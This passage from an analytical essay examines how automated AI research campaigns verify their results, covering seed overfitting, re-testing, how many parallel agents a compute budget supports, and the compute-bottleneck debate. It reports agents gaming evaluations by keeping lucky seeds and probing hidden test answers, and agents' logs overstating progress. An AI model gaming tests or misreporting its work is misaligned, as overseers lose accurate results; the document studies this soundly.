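Roth and colleagues also tested for overfitting to the evaluation data on two tasks. They let the agent choose a winner on one part of the data and scored it on the rest. The winner on FEMNIST, a handwriting task, kept a gain of 0.030. The heart disease winner was a false positive, even though the winner of the main heart disease campaign had easily passed the five-seed test.

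About 9% of the runs were for verification. Testing 11 winners and 11 baselines on five seeds each took 110 runs, compared with 1,100 in the searches. The share of compute is similar if a repeat takes about as long as an average candidate. This is far below the 58% that works best in the running example, but gains this large need few repeats, and each campaign confirmed only one winner. Finding every real improvement would have required re-testing many more candidates.

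### One lucky date

A winner can also score well because of the particular day's data it was tested on. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks of automated research on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, with more than 220 experiments. Experiments on the slower part took 9 to 19 hours each, so the agents completed only about 60 of them. The score was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommended books.

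The best model scored 6.90%, compared with 3.79% for a version that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks. The team then scored the same model on purchases from 11 different dates. It averaged 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the best date was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The improvement over the hand-tuned version fell by 23%, from 3.11 points to 2.39, which is still large.

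The highest of 11 ordinary dates would lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so 2.6 is unusually high. The agents may have adapted the model to the date they used during the search, or customers' purchases may have been easier to predict that day. Scoring the hand-tuned version on the same 11 dates would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper compares both results with the single figure of 3.79%. The team also didn't retrain the model for this check, so the 11 scores don't show how much of the gain came from a lucky seed.

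In the part of the system that used less compute, each experiment took less than an hour, and the team re-tested each early architectural choice on a larger dataset before building on it. The best score barely changed, from 0.691 to 0.692, but the paper doesn't report how many choices failed the re-test.

Some repeats were accidental. One agent tried training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, even though its instructions said this had already failed.

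### Reading the code

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) combined re-runs with human review. The system designs and runs experiments on AI agents in virtual environments such as text games. It generated about 2,000 ideas, and a researcher picked 50 that looked workable and different from each other. The system then attempted each idea five times. On average, an attempt cost $4.23 and took just over two hours. Of the 250 attempts, 41% finished, or about two per idea.

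The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas because at least one attempt had given an interesting result. Under this rule, each finished attempt gives a useless idea another chance to look interesting by luck. Three outside scientists read the papers that the system wrote about the 19 discoveries, and a majority approved 13. One author then checked the code and logs and repeated the experiments with larger samples. Only six discoveries passed both reviews.

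Luck explains only part of the loss. Three effects disappeared in the larger samples, and six discoveries relied on baselines or models that were too simple, such as agents that chose their actions at random. Two more had serious coding errors. More runs would not have exposed one of these errors, in which an agent built a map of its environment but picked random actions instead of using it.

The outside scientists had given full marks for soundness and novelty to all three effects that disappeared when re-run. Readers of a well-written paper can miss a lucky result as easily as a coding error, so reading the paper can't replace running the experiment again.

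Jansen and colleagues also ran a pilot with no human help, in which 2 of 100 ideas passed the internal review. This is one of the few measurements of how often an automated researcher's ideas succeed. It is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, a range that includes the running example's 5% base rate. More of the ideas may have had real effects, because the experiments were too small to detect any but the largest. Human selection appeared to help, since 6 of the 50 chosen ideas succeeded. The 250 attempts cost about $1,060, or $176 per surviving discovery, not counting the human work of choosing and checking them.

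### New datasets and a larger model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether winning ideas carried over to new settings. They gave nine Claude agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

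The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. They trained a model with many seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation, so a lucky seed became part of the method. They also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. A high score on this test was therefore weak evidence that an idea worked.

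The researchers tested two of the winning ideas on datasets that the agents hadn't used to develop them, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea worked on both mathematics and computer code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there.

The team also tried one of the top ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model, the data and the training system had all changed, so this result doesn't show that the original gain was luck. The researchers suspect they extracted the larger model's preferences badly, because they tried only one simple method. As in the genome studies, a failed test under new conditions is hard to interpret without an exact replication first.

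### Survival and verification share

None of these campaigns comes with a stated verification share. The table gives the estimate or bound that the published counts allow.

| Campaign | First tests | Re-test of the winners | What survived | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | 153 campaigns | Average of eight fixed seeds must clear a margin | Rejected claims not reported | Not stated |
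| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | About 10,000 training runs | 31 and 8 seeds for two leading results | Rejected claims not reported | At least 0.4% |
| Karpathy's *autoresearch* | About 700 experiments | All 20 changes together on a larger model | 11% faster training for the bundle | Not stated |
| Roth and colleagues | 1,100 candidates in 11 campaigns | Five seeds for each winner and baseline | 9 of 11 winners | About 9% of runs |
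| Chandran and colleagues | More than 220 experiments | Best model scored on 11 dates, without retraining | 77% of the original gain | Not stated |
| Jansen and colleagues | 250 attempts at 50 ideas | Outside review, code check and larger samples | 6 of 19 discoveries | Not stated |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | 800 agent-hours | Two ideas on two new datasets, one idea on a larger model | One idea on both datasets, one on mathematics only; no clear gain on the larger model | Not stated |

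Prime Intellect has also published a ledger for the August study, so readers could calculate the exact shares for both of its campaigns. The ASI-ARCH architecture search used about half of its 20,000 GPU hours for screening, leaving at most half for later stages. The few available figures run from under 1% to about 50% and cover different kinds of checking.

The two clearest counts, 9 of 11 and 6 of 19, measure different things, so combining them into an overall survival rate of 50% would be misleading. Roth and colleagues took the best of 100 candidates in each campaign and checked whether it still beat the baseline on more seeds. Jansen and colleagues took every idea with at least one interesting result and checked whether it was new, correctly coded and reproducible, so a discovery could pass a five-seed test and still fail their review. Both counts are also small. Even if each set of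 winners were a random sample, the 95% intervals would run from 48% to 98% for the first count and from 13% to 57% for the second.

Survival rates would differ even if every campaign used the same confirmatory test. In the running example, 13% of apparent wins survive at the best threshold of 1.15. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the survival rate to 22%, but the programme finds a third fewer real improvements. With the threshold still at 1.15, the survival rate would be 38% if 20% of ideas were real improvements instead of 5%. A low survival rate can therefore mean that the ideas were poor, or that the operator sensibly chose a lenient screen.

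A campaign's results would be much easier to compare with those of other campaigns if its operators published the number of ideas screened, passed, re-tested and accepted, and the compute used at each stage. They would also need to give the screening threshold and say whether the seed, data, code or scale changed in the re-test. Automated research systems already log most of this, so publishing it would take little extra work.

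## How many parallel researchers a fixed budget can support

Most of the running example's calculations assume there is always another idea to test. The operator controls the supply of ideas by choosing how many automated researchers to run. Suppose each researcher proposes 100 ideas per budget period, of which 5% are real improvements, as before, and the budget of 10,000 runs covers only experiments.

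### Where the yield stops growing

With ten researchers, the operator has 1,000 ideas and can skip screening. Each idea gets ten runs, as in the earlier design, which finds about 40 of the 50 real improvements.

Twenty researchers propose 2,000 ideas. Screening each one once leaves 8,000 runs, enough to confirm the top 800, or 40%. The threshold t that 40% of ideas exceed solves

0.95 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.05 × [1 − Φ(t − 1)] = 0.4,

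which gives t = 0.30. A real idea scores above that 76% of the time, so 76 of the 100 real ideas reach confirmation and about 60 pass it. Repeating these steps for larger numbers of researchers gives the rest of the table.

| Researchers | Ideas screened | Ideas the remaining runs can confirm | Screening threshold | Real ideas that reach confirmation | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
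| 10 | None | 1,000 | None | 50 of 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.30 | 76 of 100 | 60 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 600 | 1.11 | 91 of 200 | 73 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 400 | 1.59 | 83 of 300 | 66 |
| 80 | 8,000 | 200 | 2.08 | 56 of 400 | 45 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | None | 0 of 500 | 0 |

Eighty researchers propose 8,000 ideas, 400 of them real improvements, but screening every idea leaves only enough runs to confirm the top 2.5%. The operator can instead screen about 4,150 ideas chosen at random and still find 73 real improvements. The extra researchers then neither increase nor reduce the number of improvements found.

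The limit follows from the two-stage cost formula. An extra idea yields b·p₁·p₂ real improvements on average and takes c + qC units of compute. That compute has to come from confirming ideas that score right at the threshold, where each unit yields P(real | t)·p₂/C. The net effect of one more idea is therefore

b·p₁·p₂ − (c + qC) × P(real | t)·p₂/C.

At twenty researchers this is positive, and one more researcher adds about 1.4 real improvements. At forty, the gain is below 0.1. At eighty, with every idea screened, one more researcher costs the programme about 1.5 real improvements. The expression reaches zero exactly where the threshold is the best one for an unlimited supply of ideas. If q* is the share of ideas that pass at that threshold and each researcher proposes k ideas, the budget B saturates at

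number of researchers = B / [k(c + q*C)].

In the running example, that is 10,000/(100 × 2.41), or about 42. If each researcher proposed 1,000 ideas, four would be enough.

These figures are for a confirmatory test fixed at ten runs. An operator with only ten researchers can do better by repeating the screen, and would find 46 real improvements with the best design described earlier. From that baseline, quadrupling the number of researchers raises the yield by only about 60%.

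### What moves the limit

The next table changes one assumption at a time and sets the threshold to its best value in each case.

| Change to the running example | Researchers at the limit | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 73 |
| Twice the budget | 83 | 146 |
| Base rate of 10% | 38 | 137 |
| Gains twice as large, 3 confirmatory runs | 71 | 238 |
| Gains half as large, 40 confirmatory runs | 21 | 17 |
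| Half the compute for each confirmation | 47 | 107 |
| Half the noise in the screening run only | 58 | 142 |
| Proposing an idea costs as much as screening it | 24 | 54 |

Doubling the base rate nearly doubles the yield but slightly lowers the number of researchers the budget can support, because more ideas pass the screen and need confirming. Halving the screening noise raises the screen's predictive validity from 0.21 to 0.40 and increases the yield about as much as doubling the budget.

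Smaller gains are the most worrying effect for a long programme. If researchers find the large improvements first and the remaining ones are half as big, the same compute supports only half as many researchers.

The last row also counts the compute that research agents use to think and write code. If that compute comes out of the same budget, every idea uses more of the budget, including ideas that fail the first run.

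### More researchers or better ones

Suppose an operator with twenty researchers can either double their number or double the base rate of real improvements among their ideas from 5% to 10%. Doubling the number yields 73 real improvements, and doubling the base rate yields about 118. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the same choice for agents in general, between scaling up a single agent and scaling out across many. If errors are correlated across agents, scaling out eventually stops helping.

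Screening ideas before running any of them is one way to raise the base rate, and it uses almost no experimental compute. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a language-model system that reads two competing ideas and predicts which will score better on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 77% of the time on its main test set and 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known outcomes from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train such predictors.

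Suppose a predictor has the lower accuracy, picking the real idea 63.6% of the time when shown one real and one useless idea. If its scores for each kind of idea follow a bell curve of the same width, its average scores for real and useless ideas are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.636) = 0.49 standard deviations apart. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and the √2 accounts for variation in both scores. If the operator keeps the top-scoring half of the 8,000 ideas from eighty researchers, 68% of the real ones remain, and the base rate rises from 5% to 6.8%. The operator then finds about 97 real improvements instead of 73. With an accuracy of 77%, it would find about 117.

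Selection therefore makes it useful to have more than 42 researchers, but with sharply diminishing returns. With 800 researchers and the weaker predictor, the operator would have 80,000 ideas to choose from. Keeping the best 5% raises the base rate to about 12% and the yield to about 157 real improvements, only 60 more than with 80 researchers.

These estimates are probably optimistic. The published test compared pairs of competing ideas, and finding rare improvements among many useless changes is a different task. The predictor may also share the researchers' blind spots if both use the same language model. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that coding agents often misjudge their own ideas, and that Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. An operator can measure the predictor's accuracy by screening a few of the ideas it rejects.

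### When only the best idea counts

If the operator can use only one idea, the quality of the best idea matters more than the number of real improvements. The expected maximum grows slowly, as seen earlier, because of the shape of the bell curve. The chance that one draw exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N draws therefore lies near the point where N·e^(−x²/2) = 1, which is x = √(2 ln N). This formula somewhat overstates the maximum, but it shows why going from ten researchers to a hundred raises the average maximum by only 19%.

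On a fixed budget, even that increase can disappear, because each idea gets fewer runs. Suppose true gains follow a bell curve as wide as the noise, and the operator divides 10,000 runs equally among N ideas and picks the one with the best average. The expected true gain of the winner is

m_N / √(1 + N/10,000),

where m_N is the average maximum. One researcher gives 2.50, ten give 3.09, twenty give 3.14 and a hundred give 2.72. Dropping weak ideas in stages would improve the middle figures, but a hundred researchers use up the whole budget on first runs.

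Measured gains flatten similarly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), twenty independent agents achieved 60 to 94% of the gain from about a hundred, depending on the task. The bell-curve model predicts 74%, if the gain is measured from an average single agent. Agents that worked together in several parallel teams kept improving for longer as their number grew. Between ten and twenty agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the teams' score and 0.64% to the independent agents' score.

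*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) makes use of the fact that independent runs of the same agent often stall at very different scores. The method copies the agent's workspace into parallel branches, gives each a fresh conversation, and continues from the highest-scoring one. It beat a single continuous run across thirteen tasks with equal compute. When scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring branch brings back the winner's curse, so the operator should re-run the leaders before choosing.

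The best number of agents for this goal grows more slowly than the budget. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance rises with

log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1),

where N is the number of subagents, t is the time each one runs, and γ and β are fitted constants. With N·t fixed at the budget C, the product is largest when the two logarithms are equal, so γt = βN. Substituting t = C/N gives N = √(γC/β). Doubling the budget therefore calls for about 1.4 times as many subagents. In the running example it calls for twice as many researchers, because that operator wants every real improvement and can always use another one.

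### Duplicate ideas

The saturation calculation assumes that all ideas are different. Suppose instead that the researchers draw at random from a pool of 4,000 possible ideas. After N proposals, the chance that nobody has proposed a particular idea is about e^(−N/4,000). Forty researchers propose about 2,530 different ideas, and eighty propose about 3,460. If the operator removes duplicates before screening, forty researchers yield 66 real improvements and eighty yield 72. Duplicates therefore raise the number of researchers needed to saturate the budget and reduce what each researcher contributes. Unnoticed duplicates also use up screening runs and give useless ideas a second chance to pass.

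Shared notes don't always prevent parallel agents from duplicating work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents rewrote a software library and could see each other's finished attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them had both built the same two features, and the duplicates added nothing to the best score. The first overlap began before either attempt was visible. The second happened even though one agent had claimed the feature in the notes, because the other would have had to reread the right note to see the claim.

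One agent filed its duplicate as an independent confirmation, which is partly fair because it was a fresh implementation. But accidental duplicates repeat the most obvious ideas, which may not be the high-scoring ones that a planned confirmation would retest.

Agents also repeat each other's mistakes. Au and colleagues found that 46% of the bugs their agent encountered had already come up elsewhere in its search. A shared list of known bugs and fixes cut this to 7.8% and raised the share of programs that ran without error from 55% to 79%. If a quarter of screening runs stop crashing, the same compute tests more ideas without adding researchers.

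Ideas that aren't exact copies may still be similar. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that each added agent contributes less new diversity to the pool of proposals. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that model-generated ideas cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. Ideas can also narrow over time, as in *Automating ML for Science*, where agents began with varied proposals and later fell back on exhaustive tuning of settings. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research loops that settle on a few kinds of edit because those edits reliably move the metric, sometimes without improving the underlying system. This pattern reduces both the variety of ideas and the screen's predictive validity.

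A fixed budget supports fewer researchers if those added later have weaker ideas. With twenty researchers already running and one threshold for everyone, adding another helps only if at least 2.7% of its ideas are real improvements. With forty already running, the minimum is 4.8%.

*Automating ML for Science* also found that GPUs often sat idle while agents ran experiments one at a time. Running more researchers than these figures suggest can use that idle time, although better scheduling would do the same.

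### Gains that don't add up

Counting real improvements overstates progress when some of them can't be used together. Suppose a training recipe has 20 components, such as the optimizer and the normalization method, each improvement affects one of them at random, and only one improvement per component can be used. Forty improvements would cover about 17.4 components on average, and 73 would cover about 19.5. Going from ten researchers to forty raises the number of confirmed improvements from 40 to 73 but adds only about two usable ones, though it also gives a chance to choose a better one for each component.

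Such conflicts arose in an *AutoScientists* experiment in which six agents worked without seeing each other's results. The agents that made progress ended up with incompatible recipes. The best recipe lowered the loss from 0.998 to 0.9833 bits per byte after the group had run 50 experiments, while the coordinated system reached 0.9777 after 71. The isolated group achieved 72% of the improvement with 70% as many experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how much coordination helped. But the coordinated system had a single recipe containing its accepted changes, whereas the isolated group would have needed more runs to find out which of its changes could be combined.

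When 42 researchers work in parallel on a shared recipe, many results arrive after the recipe has changed and may no longer hold. The operator can test winners in batches, as Karpathy did, but then has to spend part of the budget on pruning runs.

### A shared baseline

Adding researchers doesn't average away the error in a baseline that they all share. Suppose the operator estimates the baseline from five runs and their average is one standard error too low, or 0.45 standard deviations of single-run noise. Every idea then looks better than it is by that amount. At the usual threshold, about 1,080 of 4,152 ideas pass the screen instead of 585, and confirming them all would take 10,800 runs, more than the whole budget. Confirming a fixed share of each batch, as suggested earlier, would keep the runs within budget.

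### Results that need no training run

Some results can be checked with near certainty using little compute. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and counting the operations in a program gives the same answer every time. If one such check settles whether an idea works, confirmation takes no extra compute. Each researcher's 100 ideas then yield five real improvements, and a hundred researchers yield 500 from 10,000 checks. The cost of the checks and the researchers, or the supply of ideas, sets the limit.

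Speed tests fall in between. Timings vary from run to run, but a test that takes seconds can be repeated thousands of times with the compute needed for one training run. The operator still has to check that the faster program gives the right output.

For this reason, the number of researchers worth running differs between parts of the same laboratory. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up research most where verification takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing architectures. They argue this from first principles and do not measure it.

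### The compute-bottleneck debate

On a larger scale, economists and AI researchers have asked whether, if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, huge numbers of them would speed up progress or run short of compute for experiments. The answer depends on how well research labour can replace compute.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is the usual measure of how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour can keep replacing compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 the two are complements, and adding labour without more compute eventually stops helping.

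Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as total calculation, they found σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a laboratory could run. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and compute perfect complements.

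The estimates differ so much because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimates of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but they could change if the ratio varied over time.

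The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but with a different price calculation, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1.

In the running example, researchers and compute are complements. Adding 1% more researchers raises the yield by about 0.45% when there are twenty researchers, but by only about 0.04% when there are forty. This decline implies a σ below 1. However, the example holds the quality of the ideas and the design of the experiments fixed, and both could improve.

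Tom Davidson had made that reply in April 2025, before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, in answer to an earlier version of the bottleneck argument. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he starts from the standard formula

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the speed of progress, K is compute, L is research labour and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the second term vanishes. With α = ½ and K = 1, the maximum speed is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present one. A ρ of −0.4, close to an estimate for American manufacturing, gives a maximum of about 6 times, and −0.2 gives 32.

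Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and choose better ideas, which is mostly not possible in a factory. More efficient algorithms would also let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips. He answers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by noting that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the previous decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

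In the running example, doubling the base rate, halving the screening noise and halving the compute for confirmation would together raise the yield from 73 to about 336, or 4.6 times. Even if every proposal were a real improvement, an operator who insisted on ten runs for each could confirm only about 800, or 11 times the original 73. Confirming more than that would require larger improvements, less noisy tests or a willingness to accept ideas on less evidence.

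Davidson's evidence for high speeds is mostly his own judgement and that of researchers he consulted. He is right to distrust the manufacturing estimates at extreme ratios of labour to capital, because they cover much smaller changes in that ratio, but this leaves the size of the bottleneck unknown. He gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

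Economic models of AI research allow for diminishing returns in several ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a parameter for parallel researchers who duplicate each other's work, but leaves out any shortage of experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that a standard growth model has no hard limit on parallel research, so enough researchers would produce unlimited progress almost at once. They also calculate that if compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, allowing for it cuts the estimated returns to automated research to a third. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

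Cunningham and colleagues put the pieces into a feedback loop. Better AI raises research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Progress accelerates without extra inputs if the product of three responses exceeds 1:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1.

They set the first factor at about 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period when its models improved by 16 points. That is a gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

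By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues believe it is getting stronger. The calculation is very rough, because it uses a survey of engineers to measure total research effort and because the response may change as experiments become the bottleneck. METR (2026), a research organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, lists experiments among the possible bottlenecks in a short note on this work, but doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

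None of these models has a separate term for verification. Whitfill and Wu mention in their text that ideas eventually need compute-intensive testing, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss the resources it requires only in their remark on which research will speed up most. Both treat experimental compute as a single quantity. In the running example, 58% of that compute goes to confirmation, and the share rises to 79% if gains halve. A model without a separate term for confirmation would omit part of the reason the same compute produces less progress as improvements get smaller.

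### What spending on agents buys

In July 2026, METR also proposed a direct way to measure returns to automated research. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers the agent's experiments as well as its language model use, so it includes confirmatory runs, though METR doesn't report them separately.

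METR tried the measure on a version of the small-model training contest that counts seconds instead of steps. It used interviews and estimates of past work to put the cost of a 1% speedup by human researchers at roughly $2,500. It then ran six AI models for up to five days and $10,000 each. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR told the agents to explore with a few training runs and confirm promising changes with eight.

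The agents' own logs overstated their progress, so METR ran at least 40 repeats of every solution with a reported improvement. In these repeats, the gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% speedup costs humans. At $1,000, they would fall to $120 and $160, and at $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

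For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speedup, so each extra dollar added less. METR attributes this to the limited kinds of improvement an agent can find. A second copy with the same abilities looks for the same ones, so running it doesn't double the gain. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings.

METR interviewed two human contributors, each of whom had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records. One said that a shortage of ideas had limited progress more than a shortage of compute. Human experts in this contest therefore seem to have been well below the saturation point, while the agents could generate variants much faster than they could find new kinds of improvement. Results in this contest are also unusually cheap to verify, since one training run takes less than two minutes. For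 a change to a large model's architecture, even a few confirmatory runs could cost more than METR's whole experiment.
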